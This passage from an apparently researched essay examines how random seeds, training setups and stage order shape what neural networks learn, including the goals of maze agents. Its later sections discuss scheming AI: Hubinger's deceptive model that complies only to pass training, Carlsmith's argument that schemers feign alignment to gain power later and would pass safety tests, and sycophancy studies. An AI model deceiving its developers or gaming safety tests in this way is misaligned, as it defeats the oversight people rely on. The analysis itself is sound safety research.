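Scale also affects which features nonlinear networks use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data with two features that each predicted the label imperfectly. In one test, one feature was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent, but the less reliable feature was 64 times as large. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on the larger feature more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. An image network showed a similar bias with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. It relied too heavily on the circle when the circle was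 larger, even if the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably.

Purely linear models showed little of this bias, probably because the two features in these experiments were wrong on different examples, so the data determined how much weight each should get. The two-weight model differs because its inputs always agree during training, so the data cannot determine this.

### Image parts that no seed used

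Changing the objective can also reveal solutions that new seeds do not. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. During training, any one of the four parts was enough to identify the label. To find out which parts a network used, Teney and colleagues tested it on collages in which only one part still matched the label.

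They trained 32 networks with different seeds and repeated the experiment five times. All the networks relied on the digit alone. They then trained sets of 32 networks with an extra term in the loss, which penalised any two networks for responding to the same changes in the input. The penalty is proportional to the dot product g₁·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are vectors that give the sensitivity of the two networks' outputs to each part of their input. The table shows the accuracy of the best of 32 networks on each part, averaged over five repeats. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

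| Part that matched the label | Different seeds only | With the extra term | Trained with only this part informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

The same architecture and data could therefore produce networks that used each of the other parts, although 160 ordinary runs had produced none. More routine changes made little difference. When Teney and colleagues tried dropout and three penalties that other researchers had proposed, the best scores on the other parts stayed at or below 55 per cent. A developer who was not looking for these solutions would probably not have found them, so it is debatable whether they count as reachable.

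### Maze agents with different training histories

Developers train current AI systems in several stages, and the choice and order of stages are part of the setup. Brown and Young studied how this choice affects an agent's goals. Each stage rewarded a maze agent for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross, and lasted 3 million steps. Twelve agents had a single stage, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young then trained eight copies of each agent for a second stage, each copy on a different red or black object. This gave 96 more agents, and no two of the 108 had the same training history.

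Each agent faced each of the 276 test pairs in 100 mazes. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training. The figure of about 90 per cent for the coherence of the agents' preferences excludes near-ties, where an agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Early goals often survived the second stage. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond, and later a red cross, still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. To check that this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose histories differed in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a colour or shape much more if it had been part of the first goal, even when the second goal did not include it.

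If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and taught the agent less about the new feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent that trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's preferences considerably, and agents often valued crosses much less when the cross came second. Order had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

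Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences, which they call latent policy gradients, reproduces these patterns by simulating training with a few numbers. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal adjusts the values until the goal is worth a fixed target amount. In a simplified version, the target is 1, all values start at 0, and each stage divides any shortfall equally between the goal's two features:

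| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 0.5. A red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so the second stage adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to cross. If the first stage uses a blue diamond instead, a red cross is worth nothing at the start of the second stage, so cross gains 0.5. The values from the first stage remain because nothing in the second stage lowers them.

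The full method also allows some features to gain value faster than others, and allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young fitted them to 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a distracting object in the maze in at least one stage. They measured error by the average KL divergence between the predicted and observed choices, so lower is better:

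| Prediction method | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the earlier stage made predictions much worse, so an agent's last goal is not enough to predict its preferences. Ignoring the order of the stages made predictions only slightly worse overall, although order matters for some pairs of goals.

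Brown and Young trained each sequence with only one seed, but they suggest that having many related sequences serves a similar purpose to repeating seeds. It partly does, because averaging over many agents tends to cancel out the effects of individual seeds. But each group of eight two-stage agents with the same first goal began as copies of one trained agent, so all eight shared any peculiarity that its seed had produced. The 96 two-stage agents therefore came from only 12 independently trained first-stage agents.

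The comparisons between individual agents are less certain. The agent that had only a weak preference for crosses after training on a red diamond might have had a stronger one with another seed. In the experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the seed alone could determine whether a maze agent followed colour or shape. Training 20 of the sequences with five seeds each would let researchers estimate the variance within and between sequences. Still, repeating the red-cross stage alone, however many times, would not have produced an agent with a lasting preference for blue diamonds from an earlier stage.

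### How much variance the seed accounts for

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared sources of variance on five tasks, including classifying small photographs and judging the sentiment of sentences. For each random element of training, they made 200 runs in which only that element varied. Drawing a new sample of the data produced the most variance in test scores. Changing the starting weights or the data order generally produced less than half as much.

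Bouthillier and colleagues also studied tuning, the search for good settings such as the step size. Developers usually tune a setup once and then repeat it with several seeds. But a search can end at different settings depending on which ones it tries. When they repeated each type of search 20 times, the resulting variance was on average about as large as the variance from the starting weights.

Each new data sample changed the test examples as well as the training examples, and the limited number of test examples seemed to explain most of the large effect of data sampling. That effect therefore doesn't show that data sampling produced the most varied models. The study measured ordinary test scores, so it leaves open which source of variation would matter most under a stress test.

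Runs that use the same data sample and tuned settings have correlated scores, because a lucky or unlucky choice of either affects them all. By the same formula as for correlated commercial models, 100 runs with a correlation of 0.5 provide slightly less information than two independent runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that even on the most favourable task, 100 runs that changed only the starting weights estimated a method's average performance about as precisely as two full repeats with new data samples and new tuning. When everything except the tuning varied, 100 runs matched the precision of between two and 100 full repeats, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 full repeats.

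The opinion piece *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that it is safe to use seeds to measure how sensitive training is to the seed, but risky to vary only the seed when comparing the performance of two methods. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers it examined contained this or another risky use.

The sources of variation rank differently from one experiment to another. The seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in Sahu and Pandey's website agents, but it often mattered more than the degree of audio compression in Ginjala and colleagues' speech systems. There is no general ratio for estimating the width of the reachable region from the spread across seeds.

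### Starting weights that no ordinary seed would produce

Random starting weights are also a narrow sample of all possible starting weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, prepared bad ones. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for training on the original images with the correct labels.

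The table gives average test accuracy over five seeds for a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10. Every network fitted essentially all the training images.

| Added to plain SGD | Random starting weights | Prepared starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Altered copies of the training images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
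| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Under plain SGD, accuracy varied little across seeds from either kind of start, so a researcher who repeated only one of the experiments would have had no reason to suspect the result of the other. The weights moved by about a fifth of their overall size from the prepared start, compared with about nine-tenths from a random one. SGD changed the bad network just enough to fit the correct labels, much as gradient descent in the two-weight model stops at the nearest perfect fit.

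In the last row, a standard training recipe removed the effect completely. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports another remedy. It starts with a similarly prepared network that already fits every correct training label but scores only 48 per cent on test images. Plain SGD would leave this network unchanged because there is no training error left to reduce. Adding random noise to the labels kept the weights changing, and test accuracy came within 1 per cent of what plain SGD reaches from random starting weights.

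No developer would prepare starting weights this way by accident, and developers would notice the result in ordinary test scores, so these particular networks are probably outside the reachable region. But developers routinely fine-tune, which also starts from prepared weights, those of a pretrained model. They may not be able to tell from ordinary scores whether that model is a poor starting point, as Yang and Park's city models showed.

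### Estimating the rate of rare outcomes

Even within one setup, a sample of runs can easily miss a rare outcome. If the outcome occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were above this limit, at least one case would have appeared more than 95 per cent of the time. For a large sample of size n, the limit is roughly 3/n.

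| Runs without a single case | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Researchers typically train large models with three to five seeds, so they could miss behaviour that occurs in nearly half of all runs. The smaller cluster of BERT models, which ignored word order, contained 12 of the 100 runs. If that is the true rate, a study with five runs would miss the cluster 53 per cent of the time, and one with ten runs would miss it 28 per cent of the time. Researchers would need 299 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of runs.

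Finding one case also leaves the rate very uncertain. Only one of 512 maze agents combined high competence with an unusual preference, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 92. At the lowest of these rates, 512 runs would have a 2.5 per cent chance of producing at least one such agent, and at the highest they would have the same chance of producing at most one.

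This calculation assumes the researchers decided what to look for before training the agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead searched their results for anything unusual, which makes the rate harder to interpret. Suppose there are 500 possible oddities, and each occurs in one run in 100,000. Researchers searching 512 agents would find two or three cases on average, and each oddity they found would seem about 200 times as common as it is. The search would still be good evidence that unusual agents of some kind are fairly common.

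A similar effect occurs with test scores. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of image classifiers, reports that accuracy varied only modestly across seeds, but it was surprisingly easy to find a seed that did much better or worse than average. These outliers are partly a result of trying many seeds. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 500 runs will typically be about three standard deviations above the average.

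These limits apply only to the setup that produced the runs. In the collage experiment, all 160 ordinary runs used the digit, which implies that fewer than 2 per cent of such runs would use another part. With the extra term in the loss, every set of 32 networks included some that used another part.

### What repeated seeds can establish

Repeated seeds are still the best way to isolate chance. When only the seed changes, a difference between runs cannot come from better data or a different objective. Runs can differ sharply even when the seed controls very little. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), image networks learned to judge whether two objects were the same. All runs of a given design started from identical pretrained weights, so the seed changed only how the training images were grouped into batches. In each of the two designs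 that generalised best, one or two of the five runs did much worse than the others on all three unfamiliar test sets.

Any divergence between seeds is a lower bound on how much trained models can differ, because including other training setups can only add models. This holds only if the divergence reflects real differences between the models. Jordan's analysis of CIFAR-10 runs showed that much of the spread in test scores can come from the choice of test images instead.

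Researchers can also draw seeds at random from a known distribution, so a statement such as "fewer than 3 per cent of runs" has a clear meaning. Training setups have no comparable distribution. Nobody can say how likely a developer is to measure an input in feet, or to train an agent on diamonds before crosses. Researchers who vary the setup therefore have to choose which changes to try, and their results depend on that choice.

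Finally, researchers need repeated seeds to interpret changes of setup. If two setups score 70 and 75 per cent on a stress test, the difference is meaningful when changing the seed typically moves the score by 1 point, but not when it moves the score by 10. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many elements of training as possible at once, which covers more possibilities with the same amount of compute. But an unusual model could then have many causes, and only further runs of the same setup would show whether it arose by chance.

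## What the cases share and what they imply about the range of reachable minds

Many of the results described so far are compatible because the experiments changed and measured different things. The table compares the main experiments, starting with internal representations and ending with goals.

| Case | What varied | Held fixed | Level measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language models | Data, objective, size | Transformer architecture | Representations | At most 16% of nearest neighbours in common, about 16 times chance |
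| Text encoders | Base model and training | Broad type of task | Representations | One rotation finds the right sentence 96–100% of the time |
| GPT-2 | Seed | Setup | Single neurons | About 1.3% recur in the medium-sized model |
| Networks that combine shuffles | Seed | Setup | Internal computation | Same algorithm, different components |
| Pythia language models | Seed | Setup | Outputs on familiar text | Larger models end up more alike, but less so on rare words |
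| ResNet-50 image classifiers | Seed | Setup | Outputs on altered images | Spread of 0.1 points on ordinary images, 2.4 on pixelated ones |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained weights, setup | Outputs on misleading sentences | 84–85% on ordinary examples, 5–55% on misleading ones |
| Commercial models, factual tests | Nearly everything | Only what developers share | Outputs | Same wrong answer in 42–60% of joint failures |
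| Commercial models, value conflicts | Nearly everything | Only what developers share | Outputs | Most models disagree on over 70,000 of about 300,000 requests |
| CoinRun agents | Seed | Setup | Goals | The same unintended goal each time |
| Maze agents, gem or green line | Seed | Setup | Goals | Some choose the line, others the gem |
| Maze agents with two training stages | Order and content of stages | Architecture, algorithm | Goals | Early goals often survive |

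The systems in the table compared by their representations are mostly large and broadly trained, while those compared by their goals are small agents that learned one kind of game. A difference between two rows may therefore come from the level measured, the size of the system or the breadth of its training. Nobody has trained a large general-purpose model many times and compared the goals of the finished models.

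### Three explanations of the pattern

One explanation is that networks agree where training constrains them and differ where it does not. The ResNet-50 runs had to learn to classify clear photographs but not pixelated ones, and their scores varied much more on the pixelated ones. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three seeds of a recipe for making a language model reason in Greek all produced reasoning entirely in Greek, of nearly the same length. But the share of questions on which the model never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

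The collage experiment fits this explanation worst. The training data left open which image part to use, yet every ordinary run used the digit. The CoinRun agents also behaved alike where their training levels left the goal open. Counting inductive bias as a constraint would account for both results, but could make the explanation circular, because one could attribute any agreement to some bias. The broader explanation makes testable predictions only if researchers measure the bias separately, as Hermann and colleagues did when they showed that networks rely too much on larger features.

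Another possibility is that agreement grows with scale and breadth of data. Larger Pythia models ended up more alike, and speech recognisers trained on more varied recordings were more consistent. Zhao and colleagues' experiment on English questions is the hardest case for this view, because networks with more layers each applied one rule more consistently but differed more from one another.

The pattern might also come from the measurements, with coarse measures showing agreement and fine ones showing difference. Vision and language models agree on broad categories but rarely on the nearest of 15 million items, and runs with equal accuracy give different answers to individual questions. This has to be true to some extent, because models that agree on every detail also agree on every average, but models can agree on averages and still differ in detail. The BERT runs are the clearest exception,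 because their average accuracy, a coarse measure, varied widely on one category of sentences. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that local similarity survived calibration better than global similarity, which would be another exception, but other researchers dispute this finding.

Of the three explanations, the one based on constraints accounts for most of the table, provided it includes separately measured biases. Broader data usually constrain a network more, which would explain much of the apparent effect of scale. Coarse measures average over the places where constraints are weak. For goals, it then matters most whether training included situations where the possible goals call for different actions.

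### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying the structure of the space of possible minds. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as software and argues that the space is infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pictured all human minds as a tiny dot on a map of this space, and suggested that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. A trillion bits could specify about 2 to the power of a trillion minds, so a claim about all of them has that many possible counterexamples.

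*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay critical of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes their central thesis as the claim that future AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones. The essay objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute.

Training would reach only a small part of the space of possible minds even if no two runs produced similar networks. Suppose the seed is a 32-bit number, which allows about 4 billion values, and developers try a million setups. They could produce fewer than 2^52 models, a negligible fraction of the minds on Yudkowsky's map. Evidence that very different networks end up alike also suggests that training reaches only a small part of the space, but that alone doesn't answer the worry about alien minds.

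Minds within a small region of the space of possible minds can also differ greatly. Humans occupy only a dot in that space, yet they include both nurses and murderers. How much of the space training covers therefore matters less than how the models within the reachable region differ, especially in their goals.

### A shared model of the world without shared goals

An agent that plans needs both a model of the world and a way to value outcomes. In the standard account, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

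Σ P(o | a)·U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. Suppose two agents know that a medicine raises a patient's chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.8. An agent that values survival at 1 and death at 0 scores giving the medicine at 0.8 and withholding it at 0.6, so it gives the medicine. An agent that values survival at −1 gets scores of −0.8 and −0.6, so it withholds it. They agree about every fact and do opposite things.

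The similarity between vision and language models is mainly evidence about how they represent the world. It doesn't show that systems built on those representations would value the same outcomes.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger takes this separation further. If training were so varied that a model could do well only by fully understanding what its developers want, three kinds of model could still succeed. The first has the developers' goal as its own, the second has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it, and the third has some other goal and complies only to get through training. Hubinger compares them to Jesus, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal, who each followed the Bible for a different reason. Because all three kinds could agree completely about what the developers want, that agreement would not show which kind a model is.

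Some evidence suggests that values converge as well. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred and used their answers to calculate how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models had substantially more correlated values, even across model families. The paper suggests shared pretraining data as a cause.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested models' choices between real tasks instead of their stated preferences. It also found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, though it cites other work that found only moderate coherence. Two models could each have coherent preferences that conflict with the other's, so greater coherence does not show that models converge.

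These results are weaker evidence about the models' goals than about their familiar outputs. Human writing contains many opinions about which outcomes are better, so a model can learn typical answers by predicting text. The commercial models that shared broad rankings of values still disagreed when two values conflicted.

Later training can also change the values a model expresses. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions, with some answers from one political, educational or religious group and the rest from another. When the models later answered reworded questions directly, they favoured the majority group more strongly than the training examples did. This effect was smallest when the models learned first from demonstrations, then from comparisons between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning.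 It remained strong when the last two stages were swapped. For each base model, every sequence of stages began from the same pretrained weights, so differences in pretraining cannot explain why the order mattered.

### Whether maze preferences carry over to broadly trained systems

The maze experiment suggests that chance could determine a system's final goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect researchers to find unintended goals in larger models too, and think rare outliers could exist among them. But they say the experiment would be infeasible with the most capable models. They also warn that their simplified mazes may not be diverse enough for agents to learn meaningful generalisations.

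The result may not carry over, partly because it depended heavily on which colour channel each agent relied on. A language model that reads about yellow lines and red gems has separate words for colour and shape, and has seen them in many combinations. Developers can also add training situations that separate the goals they have thought of, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels.

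Broad training does not remove the problem, though. BERT was pretrained on a large collection of text, but its fine-tuned copies still split between two strategies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that the fine-tuning seed also affected how harmful a language model became. No training set can distinguish every pair of goals, and a system with more uses will meet more situations that nobody anticipated. The seed may therefore matter little for choices that training covers well and much more in the rare cases where goals conflict, but nobody has tested this at the scale of current commercial models.

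Goals also depend on training history, not only on chance. Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences from training histories tracks ten numbers, although their maze agents had 4.8 million weights. If language models follow similar rules, developers might be able to forecast some effects of a training sequence before running it, but the evidence so far comes from one architecture and one kind of maze.

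### Counting the goals that fit

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will pretend to share their developers' aims, contains an influential argument about which goals training will produce. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as a way to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The strict version of the argument has four steps:

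1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If training rewards collecting gold coins, it must want gold coins, or something very close to them.
2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long term, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these goals gives it a reason to perform well for now.
3. More of the possible high-reward models are therefore schemers.
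4. Other things being equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version. The claim is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious consideration unless training would avoid it for some reason. The strict version could fail because training might favour one kind of model over another, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may go to a Mexican restaurant even in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

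Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training examples is

19,999^99,999,008.

Almost all of these functions get most of the other sums wrong, but trained networks generalise. Networks can also learn bad solutions. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers rewarded a network for failing on unseen examples. The network fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 per cent.

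They argue that the mistake in both cases is to treat every possible outcome as equally likely. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

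In the two-weight model, suppose one draws w1 uniformly from −50 to 50 and sets w2 to 1 − w1, so that every model fits the data perfectly. About 99 per cent of these models give an answer outside the range −1 to 1 on the input (1, −1), but plain gradient descent from starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5 always gives an answer inside it. The 99 per cent figure depends entirely on the arbitrary limits of −50 and 50.

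Defenders of counting have a good answer to the comparison with overfitting. Researchers could use held-out examples to detect overfitting and look for methods that avoided it. A schemer would do well on those examples too, so the success of those methods doesn't show that training avoids schemers. A commenter on the forum post also argued that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of dividing the space. The post's author replied that, of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly. We can't tell what a selection process will produce without knowing how it works.

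Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are separate, countable things. In their view, a goal is a way of summarising behaviour, so one can predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data. The maze agents show the limits of this approach, because their behaviour in training fitted both "go to the line" and "go to anything yellow", and one could not tell from the training data alone which description would hold later. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

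The seed experiments support Belrose and Pope's criticism of the strict counting argument. In the collage experiment, for example, the number of available solutions was a poor guide to what training found. But the experiments do not support Belrose and Pope's further conclusion that, without counting arguments, there is little reason to worry about schemers, because the CoinRun agents' shared bias led them to the wrong goal. Training with many seeds could eventually replace the count with a measured frequency of schemers, but this would require a test that can recognise them, because schemers would behave like other models on ordinary tests.

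### High and low path dependence

Hubinger argues that deceptive models are likely whether training has high or low path dependence.

Hubinger cites the 100 BERT runs and the variation between seeds in reinforcement learning as evidence for high path dependence. The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs badly on unseen problems for a long time and then learns the exact rule. Grokking is weaker evidence than it looks, because once a network gets every possible problem right, there are no unfamiliar inputs left on which two runs could differ. Hubinger also cites research that compared gradient descent with drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. The two methods had similar probabilities of finding a given model, which suggests that the route through training matters little. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger leaned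 slightly towards low path dependence but considered both scenarios plausible.

The scenarios have different consequences for developers:

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories with similar methods | May get different goals, so each model needs its own tests | Get similar goals, so tests of one model are informative about the other |
| A check made early in training | Informative, because early traits tend to persist | Less reliable, because later training can replace early traits |
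| Copying a safe training recipe | May require copying small details | Small differences matter little |

Real training need not match either column. Hubinger notes that both kinds of prediction could work at once. They could also both fail if small differences between setups changed the result but did not show up in early tests.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found something close to this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a partly trained language model with about a billion weights and trained each on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1 per cent of the model's training so far. All six then received identical instruction training. Afterwards, they scored within about a point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability, so a developer would have judged them interchangeable.

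Lu and colleagues then gave the copies the same further training on comparisons between answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy whose earlier training ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy whose earlier training ended with safety-related text. The standard deviations across three seeds were below 1 point, so repeating either setup alone would not have revealed the difference. The safety text had this effect only when it came last, and the effect nearly vanished when the extra text was a tiny fraction of earlier training. The experiment therefore showed that training history had a hidden influence and that earlier influences faded.

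Other evidence on early checks is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that language models pretrained on favourable writing about AI still behaved better than baseline models after both had the same later training, which included more than 2 million conversations. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked which test items led models to give sycophantic answers, telling users what they want to hear. In OLMo-3 7B, the pattern kept changing for most of pretraining. In K2-Horizon, it persisted for a while in the middle of training but predicted little about the finished model. An early check may therefore not remain valid, even if a second check soon afterwards gives the same result.

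Carlsmith avoids the term "path dependence" because it combines several distinct properties. These experiments support that choice, because a model can be insensitive to the seed, sensitive to the last 1 per cent of its pretraining text, and hard to predict from an early check.

### Narrow regions and wide regions

A narrow reachable region can be dangerous if all the models in it share a fault, as the CoinRun agents did. Carlsmith also warns that convergence between models could make scheming easier. A schemer that expects later AIs to have very different values must preserve its own goals through training if it wants those goals to shape the future. If later AIs will have similar values anyway, it can work to give those AIs power instead.

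The effect of variety among systems depends on whether harm requires one failure or many. Suppose ten systems each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. If they are identical, there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten have it and a 90 per cent chance that none does. If their faults are independent, the chance that all ten have it is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. Variety therefore helps when working systems can contain a faulty one, but it increases the risk when one faulty system is enough to cause a disaster.

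Differences between models can also be harmless. The networks that combined shuffles used different components to reach the same correct answers. A wide region even gives developers a choice of models. If 30 per cent of runs produce a safe model, five independent runs have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one. To benefit, the developers would need a test that identifies the safe model, and any schemers among the others will try to pass it.
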